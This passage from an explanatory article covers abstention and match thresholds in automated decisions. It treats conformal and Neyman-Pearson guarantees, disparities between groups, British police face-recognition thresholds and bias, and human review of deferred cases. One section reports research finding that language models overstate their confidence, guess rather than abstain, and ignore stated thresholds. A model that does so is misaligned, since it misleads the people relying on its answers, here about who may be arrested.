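Suppose there are 999 test cases and the limit is 0.1 per case. The total loss can be at most 90, which allows nine wrongful flags and no misses, or five wrongful flags and 40 misses. The method requires that greater caution never increases the loss, which is true here because a referral counts as 0. If referrals counted as a loss, a more cautious setting could increase the total, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

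Neyman-Pearson classification is an alternative that does not require a cost ratio. The user sets a maximum false-positive rate, and the developer looks for the classifier that misses the fewest people within that limit. The method is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that the best test of this kind flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios.

To enforce the limit, a tester can score *n* randomly chosen innocent people and set the threshold at the highest score among them. The chance that the true false-positive rate is still above a limit α is at most (1 − α)^*n*. For 95 percent confidence, the tester needs 59 people if the limit is 5 percent, 2,995 if it is one in 1,000, and about three million if it is one in a million.

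Class-conditional conformal prediction needs fewer cases, 999 for a limit of one in 1,000, because its guarantee is weaker. The limit holds on average over all the test sets the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky test set can produce a threshold that flags more innocent people than the limit allows. The larger Neyman-Pearson sample keeps the chance of that below 5 percent.

A limit on the false-positive rate doesn't limit the share of flagged people who are innocent. That share also depends on the base rate, so whoever sets the limit has to consider how rare the wanted people are.

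| Method | What it guarantees | For whom | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chow's rule** | Lowest expected cost | All cases on average | The probabilities and costs are right |
| **Selective classification with a risk limit** | With high probability, an error rate below the limit | Cases the system answers | New cases are independent and come from the same source as the test cases |
| **Conformal prediction** | The set contains the truth at least 1 − α of the time | All cases on average | Exchangeable cases |
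| **Class-conditional conformal prediction** | The same | Innocent people and culprits separately | Exchangeable cases within each class, and enough of each |
| **Conformal risk control** | Average loss below the limit | All cases on average | Exchangeable cases, and a bounded loss that caution never increases |
| **Neyman-Pearson classification** | With high probability, a false-positive rate below the limit | Innocent people on average | Independent test cases from the same source as the innocent people the system will see |

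### Why a guarantee may not protect the person arrested

Every guarantee in the table is an average. If a camera wrongly flags one innocent passer-by in 1,000, everyone could face the same small risk each time they pass. Or, of the 10,000 people who pass each day, the system could flag the same ten every morning because they look like someone on the watchlist. Both systems meet the same limit, but with the second, the false-positive rate for a man who resembles a wanted robber could be close to 100 percent. To guarantee a low rate for him, the tester would need many cases like his.

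Like calibration, the guarantees weaken when new cases differ from the test cases. Singh and colleagues recommend updating the cutoffs as people confirm new answers. A bank can do this because it usually learns which loans went unpaid, but police often never find out whether a match was right.

Abstention can also widen gaps between groups. Suppose a system abstains whenever its confidence is low, and its confidence is less informative for a minority than for the majority. In this invented example, the minority's high-confidence matches are wrong more often than its low-confidence ones:

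| Group | Right when the system answers every case | Right when it abstains on low-confidence cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 720 of 800 (90%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |
| Minority | 140 of 200 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Everyone | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 630 of 700 (90%) |

Overall accuracy improves by four percentage points, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 35 points. A police force that looked only at the bottom row would think abstention had made the system safer for everyone.

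Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested abstention on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Abstaining improved average accuracy but tended to magnify existing gaps between groups, and accuracy fell for some groups as the system abstained more. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for each group.

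Mao cites a later method, by Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), that aims to remove the disparity from the abstention step itself. A tester can also set a separate conformal cutoff for each group, if there are enough cases. The system may then refer one group far more often than another, so that people in that group wait longer for a decision. Separate cutoffs by race could also be unlawful. Fixing the underlying accuracy gap is better where possible.

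### Confidence and guessing in language models

Language models, such as those ICE uses to categorize tips, may produce an answer without a confidence score. An agency can ask a model how confident it is, but the stated figure is often much too high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91 percent and had an expected calibration error of 0.84. Even the best-calibrated model had an error of 0.47.

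Such a hard exam makes overconfidence look worse than it would be on routine work. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports errors of 0.16 to 0.27 in the confidence that four models stated. Recalibrated confidence had errors of 0.03 to 0.11. If a model overstates its confidence in an arrest case by even 0.16, a stated confidence of 0.95 means a 0.79 chance of being correct, which calls for a referral under the costs used above.

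Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. On most tests a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.05 points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this formally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine of ten influential benchmarks used right-or-wrong grading. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which favors models that guess.

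The published version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but if each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

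The first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, also contributes to guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that models tend to make errors about facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text, such as an ordinary person's birthday. This problem is smaller when a model extracts details from a police record, because the record is part of its input. But if the record lacks a date of birth, or a tip could refer to either of two brothers, a model that tends to guess may give an answer that points to the wrong man.

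### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) points makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 3 points for *t* = 0.75 and 9 points for *t* = 0.9. An agency could use the same formula to put its own cost ratio into a prompt.

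A test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 used 4,326 questions and penalized wrong answers. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better never to answer. It helped to have each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

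Wang and colleagues found that models responded even less to the stakes. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, and the models almost never abstained, even when abstaining on most questions would have scored best. When the researchers instead applied the right cutoff to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored higher at penalties of 10 and above. The scores were still negative because the stated confidence was too high.

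A model may abstain often without adjusting to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Changing the threshold had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right.

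Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. The model judged whether its own answer was true, Moon recalibrated that judgment against known answers, and a separate rule decided whether to release the answer. The system answered 46 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. But when Moon calibrated the system on one set of questions and used it on another, it did worse at 0.75 than if it had never answered. An agency that calibrated such a rule on clearly written tips could have the same problem with badly translated ones.

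Abstention learned through training can also be fragile. Moon trained one model to follow thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.75 the model answered only 1 percent of questions. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered more than 93 percent.

The models in these experiments are either small or from 2025, and newer ones may follow a stated threshold better. Until an agency has tested whether its model does so on the agency's own cases, it should apply the threshold in separate software and not rely on instructing the model to abstain when unsure. The test should include records with too little information to identify someone, and the agency should repeat it whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

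## Match thresholds in police use

Face recognition software can always rank the faces in a gallery, so one of them comes closest to the probe image even if the culprit isn't there. If that face scores below the threshold, the software withholds it and the operator sees "no match". This is a form of abstention, because the software found a closest face but did not show it. As explained earlier, a "no match" result gives the detective more information than a refusal to search a blurry picture.

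If police set the software to return its top candidates regardless of their scores, it always returns someone, even when the culprit is not in the gallery.

### List length and threshold

Police can limit a candidate list by setting a maximum length, such as 50 faces, a match threshold, or both, but only a threshold can leave the list empty.

Long candidate lists add little when the pictures are good. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. In 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery, the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times and second twice, and could not process the remaining picture. The testers had allowed 200 candidates per search, but the right person never appeared below second place. Long lists may be more useful with poor pictures,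 where the right person can rank much lower.

The length of the list depends on the case. The threshold for the national database is a policy decision. In 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's police forces, changed that threshold for every force.

### How British police raised the threshold and dropped it again

By 2022, Home Office tests had shown that a newly updated algorithm produced seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

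In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory had found the system more likely to suggest the wrong people when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The chiefs' council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent.

Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex. The documents also record the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". At the 2024 average of about 21,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left nearly 9,000 more without a candidate.

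The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In March 2026 the ICO was still discussing the problem with the Home Office and wanted every force to test routinely for bias, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

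The government had bought a replacement algorithm by December 2025 and planned to test it in police work early in 2026. In November 2026 the Home Office announced that forces could use it from 2027. Police will therefore have used the old algorithm for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

### What the laboratory measured

The test used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. Besides the 3,513 searches for volunteers in the gallery, the testers ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs they had left out, so any match in those searches was wrong.

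The table shows how often the software found a person who was in the gallery, and how often it returned someone else when the person was not there. The group columns refer to the person in the probe image.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
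| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1 percent rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable, because so few searches for white people went wrong that the standard error of their rate is as large as the rate. At 0.70, the ratio was only about five, but the gap was 57 percentage points, up from about 10 at 0.80. The rate for Black men at 0.80 was 0.4 percent, so women account for most of the overall rate for Black people.

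At a match threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found 97.9 percent of Asian people, 91.3 percent of white people and 86.9 percent of Black people. This gap is less serious for the people in the gallery, because a miss does not make any of them a suspect.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. However, the government's *Summary* of the test reports that over 99 percent of people were found at the police setting. In the table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate. Police therefore probably use a setting at which false positives differ widely between groups.

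The real rates are probably higher than those in the table. The national database, with 19 million faces, is about 100 times as large as the test gallery of 180,000. A false-positive rate of 2.7 percent would grow to about 94 percent under the formula given earlier for gallery size. That estimate is probably too high, because false matches tend to involve the same few people, but it shows that a rate measured on the test gallery is a poor guide to searches of the national database. The test pictures were also sharp, unlike many stills from shop cameras.

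### What the rates do and do not imply about arrests

A false-positive rate of 5.5 percent means that the software returned at least one wrong face in 5.5 percent of its searches for Black people who were not in the gallery. It is not the rate at which police wrongly arrest Black suspects, because an operator and a detective would still have to accept a wrong face before anyone made an arrest. The laboratory did not test the operator or the detective.

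The person at risk is a different person in the gallery who looks similar to the one in the probe image and usually belongs to the same group. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many people in the gallery have never faced a criminal charge. According to CaraComp, inspectors found in 2026 that forces were still holding custody photographs they should have deleted.

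To estimate wrongful arrests from the false-positive rate, police would need to know how often the culprit is missing from the gallery, how often operators confirm a wrong face and how often detectives act on that confirmation. Suppose, with invented figures, that police run 25,000 searches a month, that the culprit is missing from the gallery in half of them, and that half of those 12,500 searches still return a list of candidates. If operators wrongly confirm a face from one in every 100 of those lists, and one in ten of those confirmations leads to an arrest, police would arrest about six innocent people a month.

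The laboratory also estimated who would be the top wrong candidates if the people in the probe images had the same ethnic mix as those police arrest. Black and Asian people made up about 18 percent of the arrests it used, but 56 percent of the top wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. The share in real searches is probably lower, because the test gallery contained equal numbers from each group and the national one does not. The result is still worrying, because a single threshold for everyone can spread the risk of a false accusation very unevenly.

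By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. For the reasons given earlier, this is weak evidence that there were none. POST reports that retrospective face recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

### Live face recognition in London

With live cameras, a false alert can send an officer to an innocent person within moments. London's Metropolitan Police publishes its settings and results for each deployment. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a minimum threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of about 16,840 faces in early January. Four deployments that week scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts. Police confirmed 32 as correct, left one unconfirmed and made 15 arrests. The 0.64 threshold cannot be compared with the 0.80 in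 the database test because the two systems use different algorithms.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in 2025, and more than 2,100 arrests made with live cameras by the time of its release. In the Croydon trial of fixed cameras, police recorded one false alert among 470,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

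A trial at London railway stations shows why the rate of false alerts per face scanned is a poor guide to whether an alert is right. By June 2026, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (*1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). The rate per face was about the same as the Met's in 2024–25, but only 0.5 percent of the Met's alerts were wrong, compared with 100 percent at the stations.

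The difference between the Met's deployments and the station trial is the base rate. About 2,000 people on the Met's watchlists passed its cameras, while the station cameras apparently recognized no one on a watchlist. The station trial produced only one alert, however, which is too few to estimate an error rate. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the station trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces by September at a cost of £320,000, and that no arrests had come directly from face recognition.

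The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by should trigger a false alert. On 6 January the Metropolitan Police scanned 18,285 faces in Ilford, east London, and all 12 alerts were correct. Under the guideline, police could also have had 18 false alerts that day, which would have made 60 percent of all alerts wrong. A limit on the share of alerts that are wrong would protect people better than a limit on the share of passers-by who trigger a false alert.

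Police can also reduce false alerts by shortening the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another live system on video of volunteers walking through crowds. At a threshold of 55 on that system's scale, the laboratory expected one false alert per 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. The system recognized 89 percent of the wanted people in both cases. At a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women was about one in 3,700 with the shorter watchlist and about one in 375 with the longer one, which breaks the College's guideline.

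These estimates depend on very few errors. All seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from three volunteers, which shows that the same people can be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The sample is small, but if the alerts were independent, chance would seldom produce eight out of ten unless close to half of the people scanned were Black. The Met should publish the comparison behind its conclusion.

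None of the ten people falsely flagged was arrested. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that after another false alert, officers detained him for 30 minutes until he proved who he was.

### The police case for a low threshold

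Police have a reasonable argument for accepting many wrong candidates in a database search. If a trained operator rejects them, each one takes a few seconds to check, whereas a threshold that excludes a rapist's photograph may end the inquiry. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to search the available databases before closing any investigation that has a suspect's image, according to Biometric Update.

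The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) uses arrests to show what the technology achieves, reporting that over a quarter of the 962 arrests in 2024–25 involved people linked to violence against women and girls. But those arrests came from live cameras with very few false alerts, so they do not show that database searches need a low threshold. To show that, police would have to count the offenders they would have missed at a higher threshold.

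The laboratory's results allow a rough test of whether raising the threshold is worthwhile. Suppose half the searches are for people in the gallery. Each increase in the threshold adds some misses and prevents some wrong lists, which are lists returned for people who aren't in the gallery. Dividing the added misses by the wrong lists prevented shows how bad a wrong list must be, relative to a miss, to justify the increase.

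| Increase in threshold | Added misses per 100 searches for people in the gallery | Wrong lists prevented per 100 searches for people not in it | Worthwhile if a wrong list is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 0.02 misses or more |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.05 misses or more |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.64 misses or more |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 28 misses or more |

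Suppose a wrongful arrest is as bad as ten misses, and one wrong list in 100 leads to a wrongful arrest. A wrong list is then as bad as 0.1 misses, and police should choose a threshold of 0.80. If the checks are worse and one wrong list in ten leads to a wrongful arrest, a wrong list is as bad as one miss, and they should choose 0.85. Police can therefore use a lower threshold when operators and detectives catch more mistakes.

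In real searches, the best threshold could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would probably prevent many more wrong lists in a search of 19 million faces, but it could also hide many more culprits if the pictures are poor.

The brief change in 2024 could have settled which effect is larger. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of the right matches, whereas the police change removed three-quarters of the potential matches. Either most of the lists that disappeared did not contain the culprit, or police pictures are so poor that the higher threshold hid many culprits too. The forces' complaint about lost leads is consistent with both explanations, because a list of innocent people also counts as a lead until someone checks it.

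Police could still test the claim that the higher threshold made searches much less effective. They could take old searches in which independent evidence later identified the culprit, apply the higher threshold and count how many culprits drop off the list. They could also count how many of the searches that no longer return a list had led officers to question the wrong person. Until they publish such figures, the claim is unproven.

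### Who should set the threshold

Police forces gain from extra leads, while the people whose images are in the gallery bear most of the harm from wrong ones. This is a good reason not to let police chiefs choose the threshold alone. In 2024 the chiefs adopted a fairer threshold but dropped it within about a month. They gave no public explanation, and the regulator did not know about the change.

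Even with a new algorithm, someone outside the police still needs to decide the threshold. The Home Office now describes the replacement as "without bias", but its *Summary* said only that the software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old algorithm also produced no false positives for any group at a threshold of 0.90. If the new one's fair settings give forces too few leads, they will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold as they had with the old one.

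The Home Office says the government plans a new oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, and wants independent tests for bias. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who will judge whether each use of the technology works and how national technical standards will emerge.

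Parliament could limit how often innocent people may become suspects, and the oversight body could find the threshold that meets that limit. The body would need to test the software on real police pictures, with a gallery as large as the national one, and check the results for each demographic group. Forces could ask for a lower threshold if they had evidence that they were missing culprits, but they could not lower it themselves. Live cameras would need their own limit because officers have much less time to catch a mistake.

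For searches of the national database, police or the Home Office should publish:

- the algorithm's version, the threshold, the maximum list length and the size of the gallery
- how many searches returned nobody, how many led to an arrest, and how many of the people on the lists turned out to be the wrong person
- false-positive rates by ethnicity, sex and age at the threshold in use
- every change of threshold, with the reasons and the expected effect on both kinds of error

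The number of searches should be easy to report, because the Home Office already counts them for each police force. The 2023–24 figures it gave the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner include 31,078 searches by the Met and 3,813 by Police Scotland. Counting wrong candidates would take more work, because officers would have to record what happened after each search.

Publishing the threshold probably wouldn't help criminals avoid detection, though police might object that it would. A thief who knows that the threshold is 0.80 still can't tell what score his face will get on a shop's camera. The Met already publishes the threshold for its live cameras and continues to make arrests with them.

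## Passing uncertain cases to people

When software withholds a doubtful match, someone still has to decide what happens to the case. The earlier cost calculation for abstention assumed that a reviewer takes over and is always right. In practice there may be no reviewer, or the reviewer may make mistakes. It also matters how the system involves people:

- **Abstention:** the system gives no answer. Nobody in particular has to act, so the case may end there.
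- **Deferral:** the system passes the case to a named person or team, who decides it.
- **Approval:** the system proposes an answer, such as a candidate's name, and a person confirms or rejects it.

A British operator who checks a candidate list approves or rejects the software's proposals, and the main danger is that the operator will accept a wrong one. When software instead defers an uncertain case to a person, that reviewer may be no better than the software at difficult cases, or may never receive the case.

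### Learning when to defer

The simplest approach, as in Chow's rule, is to pass a case to a person whenever the software's confidence is low, but this ignores whether the person will do any better. A night-time still that is too blurry for the algorithm may also be too blurry for a face examiner. The software can also mistake one brother for another with high confidence, even when a local detective could easily tell them apart.

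Learning to defer is a way of training a model to take the reviewer's abilities into account. The developer needs past cases with known answers, along with the decisions that people made on them. From these, the model learns which kinds of case the software gets wrong and which kinds the reviewer gets wrong. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give the general rule, which is to send each case to whichever "expert" has the lowest total of:

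expected cost of the expert's errors + fee for consulting the expert

The software can be one of the experts, with a fee near zero. For arrests, the developer has to weight the errors by *a* and *b*. Otherwise, the model may favor a reviewer who makes few mistakes, even if most of those mistakes are wrongful approvals.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compared a model that learns to defer to a decision-maker with one that passes on uncertain cases regardless of who will receive them. Whatever share of cases they passed on, the model that learned to defer was more accurate, because it adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses.

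Training such a model is difficult because the cost jumps whenever a case switches from one expert to another, and standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Developers therefore minimize a smooth substitute, or surrogate loss. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed one that is consistent, meaning that the routing approaches the best possible routing as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. This guarantee assumes that the model can take any form. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), later work showed that if the model is restricted to a particular family, training with this loss can miss a perfect routing rule within that family. A loss proposed in 2024 solved this problem for a single expert, and Mao and colleagues extended the solution to several experts.

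A police force might have several experts to choose from, such as a face examiner, a fingerprint bureau and the detective on the case. Training a system to route cases among them normally requires every expert's answer to every past case, which is expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that consults at most one expert per training case, and is more likely to consult one when the routing rules still under consideration disagree. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the consultations. The method reduces consultations only during training, so it does not limit how many cases a reviewer receives once the system is in use.

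All these methods require past cases with known answers, which police often lack. A force would first have to build a set of cases in which fingerprints, DNA or other independent evidence settled who the person was.

### Counting the reviewer's mistakes

Even without a trained router, a police force can calculate whether a review is worthwhile. Let *f* be the fee for a review, including any harm from the delay. Let *u* be the share of innocent people the reviewer wrongly approves, and *v* the share of true matches the reviewer wrongly rejects. If police arrest everyone the reviewer approves, the expected cost of sending a case for review is:

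*f* + (1 − *p*) × *u* × *a* + *p* × *v* × *b*

Suppose a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as a miss (*a* = 10, *b* = 1), a review costs 0.1, and a match has a probability of 0.8. Arresting without a review costs 0.2 × 10 = 2, and dropping the lead costs 0.8. Now compare two reviewers who both reject 10 percent of true matches:

- A careless reviewer approves 40 percent of innocent people. The cost is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.98.
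- A careful reviewer approves 5 percent of innocent people. The cost is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

Sending the case to the careless reviewer is much better than arresting on the match alone, but worse than dropping the lead. A police force that compared the review only with an automatic arrest would wrongly conclude that the review was worthwhile.

The careless reviewer doesn't help because their approval is weak evidence. They approve 90 percent of true matches and 40 percent of false ones, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. It raises the probability that the match is true from 0.80 to 0.90, which is still below the 0.909 needed for an arrest. The careful reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability to 0.986. At a starting probability of 0.80, a reviewer who rejects 10 percent of true matches is worth consulting only if they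 approve fewer than 31 percent of false matches.

The answer also depends on the starting probability:

| Reviewer | Cost at a probability of 0.80 | Review is the best choice between |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.99 |
| Approves 5% of innocent people, rejects 10% of true matches | 0.28 | 0.43 and 0.98 |
| Approves 40% of innocent people, rejects 10% of true matches | 0.98 | 0.84 and 0.97 |

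Even the careless reviewer is useful at a probability of 0.90. Without a review, police would have to choose between dropping the lead, with an expected loss of 0.90, and arresting, with an expected loss of 1. A review lowers the expected loss to 0.59 because the reviewer stops six in ten wrongful arrests. Deferral helps when the expected loss from a review, including the reviewer's own mistakes, is lower than that from either acting or dropping the case.

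Better information can make a poor reviewer useful. Suppose the careless reviewer gets the suspect's phone records for an extra fee of 0.2 and then approves only 2 percent of innocent people. At a probability of 0.80, the cost falls from 0.98 to 0.42. Montreuil and colleagues' method chooses both the expert and the information that expert receives. It requests information only if the expected reduction in the cost of errors exceeds the fee.

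### How people respond when a system abstains

A model that learns from people's past decisions will route cases badly if people decide differently when they know software sent them the case, and two experiments show that they do.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that the software had been too uncertain to classify. The software's best guess was right for half of them. Each photograph came with that guess, a message that the software had deferred, both or neither.

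With no message, participants were right 58.4 percent of the time. When they were told only that the software had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9 percent, possibly because they expected a hard picture and concentrated more. Showing participants the software's guess made them less accurate on average. When they saw a wrong guess without being told that the software had deferred, they were right only 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent under the other conditions.

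People also tended to make the same mistakes as the software. When they didn't see its prediction, they were right on 66.3 percent of the photographs it had classified correctly, but on only 50.5 percent of those it had got wrong, which is about chance. Individual volunteers who had labeled the wider collection of photographs were right about 96 percent of the time. An examiner's accuracy on ordinary cases may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a system defers.

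This overlap in mistakes probably carries over to face matching, since both an algorithm and a person can mistake a close lookalike for the culprit. The benefit of the message is less certain, because the participants were not trained examiners, nobody's liberty depended on their answers, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. But a police force that already hides scores from its examiners could easily add a message that the software's result was uncertain.

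In the second experiment, abstention changed which mistakes people made. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. Clinicians first judged three cases alone and then six with an AI model. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

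The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions on the conditions for which the second group's predictions were hidden.

| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments (false positives) | Missed treatments (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| **Predictions shown, mostly wrong** | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| **Predictions hidden** | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought false positives back to about the level without AI, but clinicians missed as many treatments as when they saw wrong advice. They had to confirm beforehand that a hidden prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it to mean that the patient did not. Others may have focused on the causes with visible predictions.

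Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so the difference may have other causes.

If detectives responded the same way, they would drop more cases when the software abstained. At a cost ratio of ten to one, wrongly dropping a case is the less harmful mistake. But a detective who sees two candidates and a note that the software could not judge a third may focus on the two, even if both are innocent. Detectives may also take a referral as a sign of guilt, whereas a clinician has no similar reason to assume that a patient needs treatment.

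The medical experiment also made abstention look more reliable than it would be in police work. Jabbour and colleagues knew the right diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, whereas a police system would show some wrong matches. Any trial with detectives should count wrongful approvals and missed suspects separately, because a single accuracy figure would have masked the main result of the medical study.

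A system can also offer a short list of possible answers instead of abstaining. Straitouri and colleagues have studied this approach, using conformal prediction to choose the list. It suits tasks where one of the possible answers must be right, such as naming the animal in a picture. In a face search, if the culprit is missing from the gallery half the time and the examiner has to pick someone from the list, at least half of those picked will be innocent. The list therefore needs a "none of these" option, and the force should check how often examiners choose it when it is correct.

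### When a hand-off fails

Even a careful reviewer is of little use with too many cases. British police searches returned a possible match about 216,000 times in the year to March 2026. If checking each result against phone, work or travel records took an hour, it would take about 135 people working full time. A whole country can afford that, but forces would have to assign people to do it. If they add the checks to detectives' existing work, the detectives will probably rush them. In the example above, a reviewer becomes worse than no reviewer if time pressure raises their wrongful approvals from 5 percent to more than 31 percent.

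One way to prevent this is to limit how many cases the system defers. Bondi and colleagues set the limit at about 1 percent of photographs in their wildlife project, which would reduce the monthly human work from about 302 hours to at most three. The software classifies the rest. That is harmless for wildlife photographs, but police cannot let software decide an arrest just because reviewers are busy, so any uncertain case above the limit has to wait or be dropped.

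A reviewer also needs the authority to stop an arrest or order a release when a match is wrong. Without that authority, the review does not protect anyone from a false positive. The Detroit investigators who realized that Robert Williams was the wrong man could not release him.

Finally, the reviewer's decision has to reach everyone who might act on the original alert. In Baltimore County, Maryland, it did not.

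### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was eating Doritos. The county's schools use software from Omnilert to search camera footage for guns, and it flagged Allen. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent (Matthews 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Omnilert's staff looked at the alert and forwarded it to school officials and police.

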